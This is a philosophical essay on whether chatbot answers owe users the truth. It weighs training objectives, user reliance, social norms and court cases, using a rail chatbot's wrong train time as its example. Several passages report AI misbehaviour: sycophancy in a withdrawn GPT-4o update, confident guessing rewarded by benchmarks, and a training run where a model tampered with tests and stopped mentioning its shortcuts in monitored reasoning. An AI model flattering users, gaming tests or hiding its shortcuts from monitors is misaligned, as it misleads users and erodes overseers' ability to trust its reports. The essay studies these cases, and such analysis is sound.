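Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a view of this kind about meaning. They start from Stevan Harnad's example of a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more symbols, and the system seems to have no way to connect any of them to the world. A model trained only on text appears to be in the same position. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* asks whether such a model's internal states represent things like grapefruits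 and governments, or only words and sentence structures. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tuning on human feedback can give a model the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. This is plausible, because people judge replies partly by how things are, so the facts influence which features survive tuning. But they don't claim that models understand language or have any conception of truth. Even if a state of the model represents the last train, it takes a further argument to show that the model's replies ought to be true.

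The rail chatbot's training history may not supply that argument. True replies and popular replies mostly coincided, but "23:40" was false and might well have pleased the passenger when she read it. Whether that reply was a failure depends on whether the relevant features survived training because they produced true replies or because they produced approval. One test is whether they would have survived if their replies had been just as pleasing but false. If passengers rated the replies immediately, before going to the station, the features would have survived, which suggests that their function is to win approval. If passengers rated them the next morning, the function looks more like giving the right time. It would be odd if the timing of other people's ratings decided whether this passenger got a wrong answer.

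Butlin also distinguishes functions from goals. AlexNet's parts have functions, but AlexNet has no goals, because its outputs in training never affected its later inputs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to a score, and can favor an output because of what it leads to. For example, a move in an Atari game may earn no points but make a high score possible later. Butlin thinks systems trained this way have goals and count as agents in a minimal sense, but models trained only to predict the next word do not. A chatbot tuned with reinforcement learning on whole replies might qualify, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. It would then be more like a speaker than AlexNet is, but on this account its goal would be a high reward, and it would not necessarily aim at truth.

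### Outputs that are supposed to describe

Butlin and Viebahn hold that something can assert only if it is open to sanctions and produces outputs with descriptive functions. Roughly, an output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to fit the facts. A fuel gauge's reading has one, but an order does not, because it is supposed to get somebody to do something.

Butlin and Viebahn hold that models with no training beyond pre-training fail this requirement. The reason seems to be that pre-training favours whatever helps to predict text, and the text includes novels, jokes and lies as well as timetables. If such a model continues the words "The last train leaves at" with a time that suits a detective story, it may have done what its training favoured. The sentence isn't supposed to be true, even if it happens to be.

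They allow that models tuned for "correctness" or "groundedness" may meet the requirement. A grounded reply is, roughly, one that reliable sources support. When engineers reward such replies, the features that survive do so because they make replies fit the facts, or at least the sources. A false reply from such a model is then a failed description, like a wrong reading on a fuel gauge.

The rail chatbot is a borderline case because its engineers tuned it on ratings. If the tuning favoured pleasing replies, the answer "23:40" may no more have the function of describing something than a compliment from a salesman whose manager pays him for customers' smiles. But the compliment can still be false, and a customer who relies on it can still have grounds for complaint. If the rail passenger has such grounds too, they can't come from the tuning.

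### The model that is 60% sure

Kalai and colleagues think that models keep giving confident false answers after tuning partly because of how people score them. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose the rail chatbot's model assigns a 60% probability to the last train leaving at 23:40. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, the expected score for answering is 0.6, so the model should guess. It should guess at any probability above zero, because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. Now suppose a wrong answer scores −3. The expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain, which still scores 0.

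If a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is greater than t. A threshold of 75% therefore corresponds to a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. (The paper gives the first penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question.

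The model's evidence about the train is the same under both schemes, but the best response changes from "23:40" to "I don't know". One could take this as a change of norm, since the first scheme permits any guess and the second resembles a reasonable-belief norm. The proposed instruction to answer only if confident enough also sounds like a rule and not just a penalty.

But the rules of a test apply only to answers in that test. A student who guesses in an exam has usually done nothing wrong, because everyone understands that exam answers are attempts. The passenger, however, wants to know when to leave. If the chatbot presents a guess that is 60% likely to be right as a plain statement, it misleads her about how far she can rely on the answer. This is true whether the engineers deducted 3 points for mistakes or none. Kalai and colleagues make a similar diagnosis when they write that language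 models are always in "test-taking" mode.

They also call the usual evaluations misaligned, which makes sense only if the evaluations ought to track something besides the score. They say the thresholds could be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them. A test with a random threshold can be fair, but such a threshold could hardly determine how careful a rail enquiry service has to be.

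No penalty could reproduce the knowledge norm either. In the lottery case, with a million tickets and one winner, "Your ticket did not win" is 99.9999% likely to be true. For abstaining to score at least as well as saying it, the penalty for a mistake would have to be at least 999,999 points. With a penalty that high, the model should also refuse to answer almost every ordinary question, including many whose answers people would say they know.

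Changing the scoring is therefore best understood as changing an incentive. The change may be a very good one, since a passenger who reads "I don't know" will probably check the departure board and catch her train. But the reason to make it is that confident guesses were already a poor way to answer her.

### When a higher score means worse behaviour

Companies have sometimes met a training target and then decided that the result was bad. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it, though some expert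 testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI treated the update as a mistake. If the reward had set the standard, the update would have been a success, at least by what the new ratings measured. We can't tell from the episode where OpenAI's standard came from. It might have come from its published intentions, or from what users could fairly expect of an adviser. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, so its account of the cause is a judgment, not the result of a controlled comparison.

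Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly sensitive to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning reward in a way the engineers did not want (reward hacking), such as tampering with the tests that a piece of code has to pass. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

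The engineers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but instead it mentioned them less often. This was one small run, the evidence was signs of shortcuts rather than confirmed ones, and the model was not addressing its reasoning to a customer. Still, the result is awkward for attempts to derive the intended norms from training as selection. If silence about shortcuts persisted because it avoided a penalty, then by Butlin's rule it has the function of avoiding that penalty, and a model that openly described its shortcut would be failing to perform that function.

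Butlin could accept this. He uses "norm" very broadly, for any non-arbitrary standard of correctness or of better and worse performance, and he doesn't have to say that everything with a function is desirable. But then training can produce norms that favour concealment, and a passenger who wants an honest answer has to appeal to something else.

### A cause or a standard?

A sceptic might object that it was a mistake to look for norms in a training objective at all, because the objective describes a cause. It helps to explain why the model answered "23:40", much as gravity helps to explain why water collects in a valley. Water that stays in a pool halfway down the hill hasn't failed at anything, and neither has a model whose loss has stopped falling.

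Engineers choose training objectives for reasons, whereas nobody chooses the slope of a hill that a ball rolls down. A teacher's marking scheme affects how her pupils write, but it is also a standard because she adopted it to measure good essays. Engineers similarly use ratings because they want helpful replies.

Suppose a typing error reverses the ratings, so that tuning favours replies that passengers dislike. The resulting rude replies meet the objective in the program, but they clearly do not meet a standard for enquiry services. The reply to the sceptic implies the same, because nobody chose that objective. Butlin also remarks that forms of learning have functions of their own. By that account, the tuning procedure exists to improve replies, so when it makes them worse, the procedure itself has malfunctioned. The same could be said of Google's misplaced penalty.

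The reply seems to answer the sceptic, but it makes the objective less important. If the reason for choosing an objective is what makes it a standard, that reason also limits its authority. A teacher who finds that her marking scheme gives high marks to bad essays will change the scheme rather than conclude that the essays were good. Her standard is whatever she was trying to measure, and a chatbot's standard would likewise depend on what its designers wanted. But the rail company might have chosen ratings because contented passengers buy more coffee, and that reason gives us no grounds for calling a pleasing false answer a failure.

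In some cases the objective does seem to be the whole standard. A research group might build a model only to predict text. If the model gives a low probability to what people actually write, it has failed by the only measure anyone applied to it. But the group isn't using the model to inform people, for example about when a train leaves.

### Training and the passenger's complaint

Whether "23:40" is an error depends on the training objective. The answer is an error under the pre-training objective only if it differs from what the training texts would lead one to expect. It is an error under a checked-answer objective if the answer key contains the new time. It may have been a success under the ratings that the rail company's engineers used.

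The training view does better than the simple design view in one version of the secret order. Suppose the company bought a model that its developer had tuned for correctness, and only instructed it to name late trains. The instruction doesn't change the model's history, so its answers would still have the function of being correct, which "23:40" would fail to perform. However, developers also tune models to follow instructions, and the false answer follows the company's instruction. If the company retrained the model to prefer late times, even the function of being correct might disappear. A company can retrain a model far more quickly than it can build a new history for a product.

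The content of a training objective can be extremely precise, down to the number of points deducted for a mistake. But different objectives require a model to match texts, please raters, agree with an answer key or reach a level of confidence, and none of these is quite the same as saying only what is true or only what is known. The passenger also can't tell which objective shaped the answer on her screen.

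A training objective also gives a passenger nobody to complain to when a chatbot tells her the wrong train time. Engineers who choose an objective carelessly may wrong the people who later depend on the model, but only if they already had a duty to take care, which choosing an objective doesn't create. Passengers come closest to having a say in training through their ratings. Someone who missed her train last winter and gave the answer a thumbs-down helped shape the present chatbot. She did so because she already thought that an enquiry service should give the right time.

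## Can users create norms by relying on the answers?

A passenger who gives a chatbot a thumbs-down for a wrong train time is holding it to a standard. Perhaps passengers also create that standard by asking the chatbot for times, planning their evenings around its answers and complaining when an answer is wrong. On this view, the chatbot is required to give the right time because people treat this as a requirement.

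### Prediction and entitlement

Relying on something doesn't by itself oblige anyone to provide it. In Katherine Hawley's example, John's colleagues rely on the extra sandwiches he brings to work, but he doesn't owe them any. In Kelp and Simion's terms, they have a predictive expectation that he will bring some, but no grounds for a normative expectation that he ought to.

People can also have a normative expectation without a predictive one. Commuters on a bad line don't expect the 8:15 to be punctual, but they think it ought to be, and they complain when it isn't. Passengers might likewise keep thinking that a chatbot should give the right time long after they have learned to doubt it.

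Now suppose that a co-worker, Priya, stops packing lunch because of John's sandwiches. If John doesn't know this, he still owes her nothing. If he knows and lets her carry on, he probably ought to warn her before he stops, though he doesn't have to keep bringing her lunch indefinitely. If he told her not to bother packing lunch because he always brings plenty, she can fairly complain on the day he forgets. Priya relies on John equally in all three cases, but his obligations differ because of what he knows and what he has encouraged. The rail company knows that passengers use its chatbot's answers to plan journeys, and it encourages them to do so.

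### From habit to norm

As Graham points out in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (2023), a community has a social norm when its members share an expectation about appropriate behaviour and enforce it by praising people who conform and blaming or penalising those who don't. A person may need to exercise for her health without being subject to any social norm about it. Graham thinks the norm of assertion is at least a social norm, whatever else it may be, because a rule that merely belonged to assertion by nature would not explain why anyone enforces it. The rule that people enforce may even be more lenient than the official one, as in professional basketball, where referees rarely apply some rules against contact.

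Such a norm could develop around a chatbot gradually. At first, a few passengers check its answers against the departure board. The answers prove reliable, so more passengers stop checking, and they know that others have stopped too. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the passenger trusts the chatbot less, but she also complains, and people who caught their trains agree that she has a point. The company corrects the timetable, pays for her taxi and apologises. Once this has become routine, a company that dismisses a complaint is departing from an arrangement it has long taken part in.

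The rail company and its passengers did not have to agree to a rule. Sguario (2025), in *Assertion as a Normative Act*, uses game theory to explain how assertions between people could entitle hearers to expect things without any explicit agreement. Speakers and hearers share an interest in exchanging true information, so they settle into an equilibrium that serves it, roughly a pattern of behaviour that nobody would gain by abandoning alone. This makes the hearers' normative expectations legitimate. The company and its passengers may have settled into a similar pattern. Passengers ask because the answers are usually right, and the company keeps them right because passengers would otherwise telephone.

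But an equilibrium alone isn't enough to create a norm. If the company neglects the chatbot and passengers ignore it, neither side would gain by changing course alone, but nobody is entitled to anything. John and his co-workers may be in equilibrium too, if he enjoys giving sandwiches away and they enjoy eating them. Sguario's account depends heavily on the cooperative pursuit of truth, and people have to bring that aim to the practice.

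Freiman and Miller call the user's side of such an arrangement quasi-trust. They observe that people have normative expectations of instruments but not of the sun and moon. If an eclipse came an hour late, astronomers would revise their calculations rather than blame the moon.

The idea that users create norms by relying on answers may be circular. Kelp and Simion think a normative expectation is warranted only where a norm already imposes the duty. If so, the passenger's quasi-trust can't have created the norm that warrants it. Distinguishing one person's expectation from a community's avoids the circularity. Someone who joins a queue is entitled to expect that others won't push in, because a norm of queueing already exists. Yet that norm may consist only of many people having this expectation and acting on it. In the same way, each passenger's quasi-trust can respond to a standard that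 passengers sustain together. A single user therefore can't create a norm by trusting a chatbot, however firmly.

### What users may expect of the makers

Sanford Goldberg once put instruments in the same class as tree rings. On that earlier view, as Freiman and Miller describe it, a person who relies on a thermometer is only as justified as her own grounds for relying on it, such as its track record. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg holds that social practices entitle users to expect certain things of the people who design and manufacture instruments, and that whether a user's belief is justified can depend on whether those people have met those expectations.

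Goldberg applies this to Bertrand Russell's example of a person who looks at a stopped clock and happens to read the correct time. Philosophers usually say that her belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge. Goldberg thinks the verdict depends on how people look after clocks. If she is entitled to expect that somebody winds them and checks that they are running, the failure to do so may defeat her justification. If there is no such practice, the usual verdict stands.

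On this account, whether anyone failed the passenger depends on why the chatbot gave the answer "23:40". If the company moved the train and forgot to update the timetable, it neglected maintenance that passengers were entitled to expect. But if the chatbot is right 999 times in a thousand and this was the exception, everyone may have done all that passengers could fairly ask, even though the answer was false.

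Goldberg still sees a difference between instruments and speakers. Freiman and Miller illustrate it with a father, Sam, who takes his daughter's temperature. The thermometer's makers may have assured him that it is reliable in general, but not that her temperature is 38.2°C. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she vouches for that claim. Freiman and Miller reply that people also pass on claims without vouching for them. In their example, a constable on patrol asks how his wife is, and the question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour. When the paperboy returns with "She's fine, Constable", he is responsible only for passing the message on accurately.

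That is fair to the paperboy, but the constable's wife, the source of the message, does vouch for it. When a chatbot composes a new answer, there may be nobody behind it who vouches for it. The proxy view would give the company that role. On Goldberg's account, the company is instead answerable for how it builds and maintains the chatbot.

It also leaves part of the standard unexplained. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Goldberg's *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, the expectations he discusses concern how people form and revise their beliefs, and they presuppose the goal of true belief. If so, they don't create that goal. A chatbot without beliefs also couldn't be the target of such expectations, though its engineers could.

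### The role a machine takes over

Rune Nyrup accepts Simion and Kelp's general account of trustworthiness, but his account of an AI system's obligations starts from the social practice the system takes part in, not from its functions. Following Sally Haslanger, he defines a social practice as a pattern of learned behaviour that lets people use shared meanings to coordinate and hold each other to account. A system takes part if it performs a task that plays the same role as a meaningful action in the practice, or one that contributes to what the other participants do.

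On Nyrup's account, a system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role, given how its presence changes the practice. These are roughly the norms that would best enable the practice to achieve its social function, and they may differ from those that governed the role when a person filled it.

His main example is medical diagnosis. Telling a patient that her biopsy was positive counts as a diagnosis only if the right kind of person does it in the right setting. When it counts, the speaker must have suitable evidence, and the patient gains access to treatment and may be excused from her usual duties. In modern Western medicine, a diagnosis should also help her decide what to do with her life, so someone has to explain what the illness is, what probably caused it and what may happen next.

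Suppose a hospital installs a system that makes diagnoses but cannot explain them. If the doctors still understand each patient's condition, they can do the explaining, so nothing is lost and the system has no obligation to explain. But the doctors may come to rely on the system so much that they lose this understanding. Then nobody can explain the diagnosis, and Nyrup concludes that the system has an obligation to do so. The system may not have changed. Its new obligation comes from a change in the people around it, and could not have come from its design, history or training.

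The same reasoning applies to train enquiries. While clerks staff the enquiry desk, a chatbot that gives only departure times may be good enough. If the company closes the desk, passengers lose the clerks who would have warned them that the last train has been filling up early this week. Someone or something ought to take over giving such warnings, and on Nyrup's account it may well be the chatbot.

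Kelp and Simion object that the account would bring too many things under moral norms. Many artifacts and natural things participate in social practices, and nobody thinks that moral norms apply to them. Restricting the account to machines in human-like roles, as Nyrup does, doesn't help, because machines have replaced people throughout manufacturing. Kelp and Simion find it implausible that a factory machine is subject to moral norms because a worker used to do its job. They accept that moral norms govern whether and how people should use AI, and whether they should modify it.

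The objection would be decisive if a machine inherited every duty of the worker it replaced. A welder in a car factory has to make sound welds, and she also has to treat the apprentices decently. The robot that replaces her takes over only the welding. It makes sense to say that the robot ought to make sound welds, and Nyrup's formula allows for this division because it matches a system's obligations to what the system does and what the people around it still do. He also says that his account doesn't attribute moral responsibility to machines. The factory example counts against the version on which moral norms apply to the machine itself. Kelp and Simion suggest that version as an improvement before rejecting it.

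Still, the example shows that Nyrup's definition is somewhat loose. If contributing to what participants do were enough, a doctor's pen would take part in diagnosis. A better definition would rely on the idea of a meaningful action. Nobody treats a weld as telling them anything, but passengers and staff treat an answer at an enquiry desk as telling someone when her train leaves, and so as something she may act on and complain about.

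A more important problem for the idea that users create norms is that Nyrup appeals to norms that *should* govern a role, which may not be the ones that anybody expects or enforces. If they are whichever norms best serve the practice, then usefulness grounds them, and Ichikawa's objection that usefulness supports too many rules also applies. Nyrup calls his formula an approximation because practices can serve unjust ends. He considers defining a social practice as one that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other appropriately accountable. That might exclude unjust practices, but it takes the account even further from what users actually do.

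### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

People enforce social norms with blame and penalties, and Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can make assertions only if it can suffer such sanctions. According to Williams and Bayne in *Chatting with Bots*, this requires that the people who deal with a speaker keep track of its credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and tuning on human ratings may make some models sensitive to this. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current models. It could be bad for a model only if the model had interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

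They defend the requirement by imagining a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record, yet it seems wrong to say that anyone has sanctioned it or that its readings are assertions.

Users' responses to chatbots seem to work much like that button. Engineers may use a passenger's thumbs-down, along with thousands of others, to adjust a later version. If she types that the train left at 23:10, the chatbot will probably agree and say it is sorry, but unless someone changes the system, it may still tell the next passenger 23:40. Retraining has a more lasting effect, but if the model has no interests, it is a more elaborate recalibration. The polite reply doesn't change this. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots lack the linguistic agency to apologise,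 even if they can assert. A real apology requires a speaker with beliefs about herself, whereas a chatbot uses "I" because its training texts are full of it.

So ratings, corrections and retraining are not sanctions in Butlin and Viebahn's sense. But their requirement concerns what it takes to be an asserter, and a standard can apply to things that nobody can punish. For example, the thermometer's readings were wrong even before it recalibrated itself. Enforcement also doesn't have to fall on whatever produced the fault, just as diners who send back cold soup penalise the restaurant rather than the soup.

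Williams and Bayne draw a different lesson from the same facts by comparing chatbots with small children. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!" She has a shaky grasp of what she is saying and of what her listener knows, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. But adults begin to track how far they can believe her, and she learns when they correct her, for example by telling her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call such speech proto-assertion, and think it is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking.

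Williams and Bayne think chatbots are proto-asserters with a different mixture of features from toddlers. Chatbots defend and retract claims much better than toddlers do. They may also have something like beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true, and by altering this activity they could make the models treat false statements as true. The thermometer with the button has none of these features, so Williams and Bayne can deny that it is a proto-asserter. Green and Michel doubt that anything could be a speech act to some degree, since one either promises or doesn't. But the capacities that speech acts require develop by degrees, and a theory of assertion has to account for children who have only partly developed them.

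The comparison suggests that people can apply a standard to a speaker who cannot yet be blamed for missing it. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot owes anyone the truth. Adults correct a toddler partly for her own sake, because she is becoming a full participant. If a railway put a toddler on its enquiry desk and she sent someone to the wrong train, nobody would blame her.

### How people judge machine statements

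If the norms consist of shared expectations, people's judgments are direct evidence of what the norms are. On the other accounts, the norms have some other source, and surveys of those judgments show only what people believe about them.

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. Each read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks for the manager, and Ken, who thinks that she is in her office and doesn't want interruptions, says that she isn't in the hotel. Ken is an experienced employee in some versions and an advanced robot in others. In half of the versions, the manager has just left without Ken knowing, so his statement happens to be true.

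| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be lying when the statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| Judged to be lying when it was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The gap in the lower row was not statistically significant. Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. They blamed the robot almost exactly as much as the human, and blamed both more when the statement was false.

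These results support the view that people extend a norm of honesty to machines. But the story tells participants what Ken thinks and describes the robot as able to make its own decisions, so they didn't have to work out whether a machine could have beliefs. Only 143 people read the accidentally true versions, and a larger sample might have shown a real difference there. Those participants were significantly more willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the human than to the robot. Equal treatment is not the general rule, either. Kneer cites earlier work in which people thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

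The standard also varies with what a machine is dishonest about. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read about a robot that lied about the outside world, concealed a capacity it had, or seemed to have a capacity it lacked. Participants judged concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that they found it acceptable for a robot to lie about the world to spare someone pain.

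The rail chatbot's answer was a mistake, not a lie, so research on errors is more relevant. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examined how users react when chatbots apologise for made-up information, bias and factual errors. Participants credited chatbots with moderate agency (a mean rating of 3.77) but disagreed about responsibility. About 31% attributed control to the humans behind the system, including developers and users, and one participant called chatbots "nothing more than an elaborate set of code".

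People seem to agree that machine statements can fall short of a standard, but disagree about who is responsible when they do. Kneer warns that people who blame a robot may blame the humans who use it less than they deserve, and reports that he and Michael Stuart found this in experiments. A practice of blaming chatbots could therefore benefit the companies that run them.

### Credulous users

Suppose a man decides that a toy displaying random numbers is showing him train departure times. He relies on it completely and is furious when he misses a train. The toy has not failed him, because nobody else shared or encouraged his expectation.

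Having many credulous users would not necessarily change this. If thousands of people started consulting the toy, the manufacturer would be in the same position as John when he finds out about Priya's lunches. It ought to tell them that the numbers are random, but it wouldn't have to start making toys that give accurate information about trains. The travellers who plan journeys using the timetables a model invents for a railway game have a better case, because those timetables are usually right. Even so, the engineers' first duty seems to be to warn them. The engineers more plausibly have a duty to supply correct times if they start advertising the timetables to travellers or charging them for access.

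Users' reliance therefore cannot support the norm that the rail passenger appeals to unless the provider also contributes. The reliance must also be reasonable, which depends partly on the record of similar services. Goldberg makes the related point that someone familiar with the practices surrounding instruments can infer that the makers of an unfamiliar one have probably followed the norms.

### Disclaimers

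Suppose the rail company now prints "This chatbot can make mistakes" under every answer. Passengers who trust the answers less because of the notice aren't necessarily owed less, since the commuters on the bad line show that entitlements don't simply follow predictions. Similarly, a clerk who wears a badge reading "I sometimes get things wrong" has told passengers something true, but she hasn't given herself permission to be careless, let alone to lie.

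People do lower what others may expect of them by hedging. A clerk who says "I think it's 23:40, but check the board" tells the passenger which answer to doubt. A notice under every answer doesn't help her decide which ones to doubt, so she can act on it only by checking everything, which defeats the purpose of asking. The company presumably hopes she won't do that. It needs passengers to keep expecting reliable answers, so it would be odd if the notice could cancel that expectation.

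Goldberg suggests a more respectable use for such notices. He thinks people are entitled to expect someone to tell them when an innovation affects how they use an instrument. If the company replaces a program that looked up times with a model that sometimes invents them, passengers need to know. A prominent notice does for them what John's warning does for Priya, and a passenger who ignores it bears some responsibility for what follows.

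Whether the notice also lowers the standard for answers depends on how people respond. If passengers began to check every answer, stopped complaining and treated the chatbot as a rough guide, the norm would weaken because the practice would have changed. The company cannot bring this about just by publishing a sentence, but unfortunately it might do so by giving poor answers for years until people gave up. A passenger who still protested would then be asking for a norm that ought to exist, and Nyrup's account would support her better than Graham's.

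### When users reward flattery

People also enforce standards they would not defend. Users may rate a chatbot highly for praising their business plan and poorly for finding the flaw in it, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 illustrates. If a norm is whatever people reward, these users have created a norm of flattery.

But people can reward a kind of answer without approving of it as a standard. Most people who asked for an honest opinion would be annoyed to discover that the chatbot praises every plan. Their annoyance is evidence of the norm they accept, even if the praise pleased them and they rated it highly before they knew. A social norm should depend on what people would criticise once they understand what has happened.

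This reply works only while people would still mind false answers. Some users want comfort and know that they are getting it, so a false compliment to them may break no norm, just as participants in the robot study accepted a lie that spared someone pain. A community that stops caring whether its chatbots' factual answers are true is more worrying. Sguario argues that when people no longer pursue truth together, as in some political argument, assertions no longer entitle hearers to anything. By the same reasoning, a community whose members all knowingly and happily accept flattery would have no norm of truth left to enforce. Anyone who thinks that chatbots ought to tell these people the truth anyway must find the reason outside the community's practice.

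### What the passenger was entitled to expect

The rail passenger's own practice is a stronger basis for norms. People have asked for train times at enquiry desks for generations, and they treat a wrong answer as a fault. That is why "23:40" was a failure even though every component worked. Botanists rely on tree rings too, but when the rings mislead them, they criticise each other for misreading the rings and never criticise the tree, so misleading rings don't count as a failure.

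A secret order to name late trains would not lift the requirement, because the company's private wishes are not part of what passengers and providers openly expect of each other. Here that expectation grounds the norm, whereas the design view had to bring it in from outside to explain what was wrong with the order.

It is less clear what the practice requires. Graham argues that people do not enforce a truth norm even on each other. Part of his evidence comes from Marsili and Wiegmann, who repeated the Rolex experiment and found that 180 of 202 participants said Maria should not claim to own the watch that her inventory wrongly lists. Half of the 180 could then select any of three reasons, and 91% selected that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, while only 10% selected that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half were asked whether she would also break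 a rule, and 64% said she would only fail in her intention. Most participants apparently saw a false statement as unsuccessful but not forbidden.

If passengers judge enquiry services in the same way, they require answers to have good grounds and hope that they are true. A chatbot that repeated an outdated timetable would then have given an unsuccessful answer, and the company would have broken a rule by failing to update the timetable. Nobody seems to have run the Rolex experiment with a chatbot in Maria's place, and people may be stricter with a machine they consult only for facts.

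Different kinds of answers call for different standards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "It's raining" is correct if it is raining, whereas advice to seek therapy is correct only if it serves an end that the listener has reason to pursue. They also expect ideals of good conversation to differ between science, democratic debate and creative work. A norm that arises from practice can accommodate this variety, since people already expect different things from a timetable than from a poem.

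The practice binds whoever provides the service, because providers can understand complaints, suffer from them and act on them. They owe the duty to everyone who uses the service as intended, including a passenger on her first visit who has not yet come to rely on it. For newer uses, the expectations may not have settled. If she had asked a general-purpose chatbot with no connection to the railway, some people would say it should have given her the right answer and others would say she should have known better than to ask it. There might not yet be a norm that settles the question.

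## Which source of duty do courts and legislators use?

To make someone pay for the rail passenger's taxi, a judge has to say who owed her a duty, what the duty required and why it applied to them. The false sentence on the screen doesn't by itself establish why the duty applied. So whenever a court holds someone liable for a machine's false statement, it relies on some fact as the ground for the duty, even if the judge never describes it that way.

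Lawyers have two main ways to ground a duty concerning machine-generated statements. One is to treat the statement as somebody's speech. The law of misrepresentation then protects people who relied on it, and the law of defamation protects people whose reputation it damaged. The other is to treat the system as a product and the false statement as a sign that the product is defective. The claimant then has to show that the product was unsafe and that it harmed her, but not that anyone told her anything.

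### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot's reply about bereavement fares. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver on the day his grandmother died in Ontario. The website's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days. He got no refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

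Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to saying that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The well-known claim that the chatbot was responsible for itself is therefore Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument.

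Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. This is simpler than the proxy view because Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, like the words on a poster, and so did not need a representative with authority to speak.

Moffatt also had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result, because a company can make a false statement without being liable for it. Rivers derived the duty from their commercial relationship as service provider and customer. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. His reasoning thus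 combines the company's responsibility for what it publishes with the customer's reasonable reliance. He did not rely on the designers' intentions or the chatbot's training, and Air Canada offered no information about either.

The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used a total of $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to a slip in the arithmetic.)

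Rivers applied a duty to take reasonable care, which is less demanding than a duty to say only what is true. The rail passenger's claim would therefore depend on why the chatbot was wrong, as it would under Goldberg's account of instruments.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) regards the tribunal's decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned other lawyers that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. An airline employee argued the company's side, and the airline relied on contract terms it never produced. Rivers, the tribunal member, said only that the airline had not proved a contractual defence, so a company with suitable terms might do better.

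### Which reader counts?

Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. Several attempts failed before ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued, and the court let the case proceed at first, but in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason decided it for OpenAI without a trial (Haynes Boone, *Defamation in the AI Age*).

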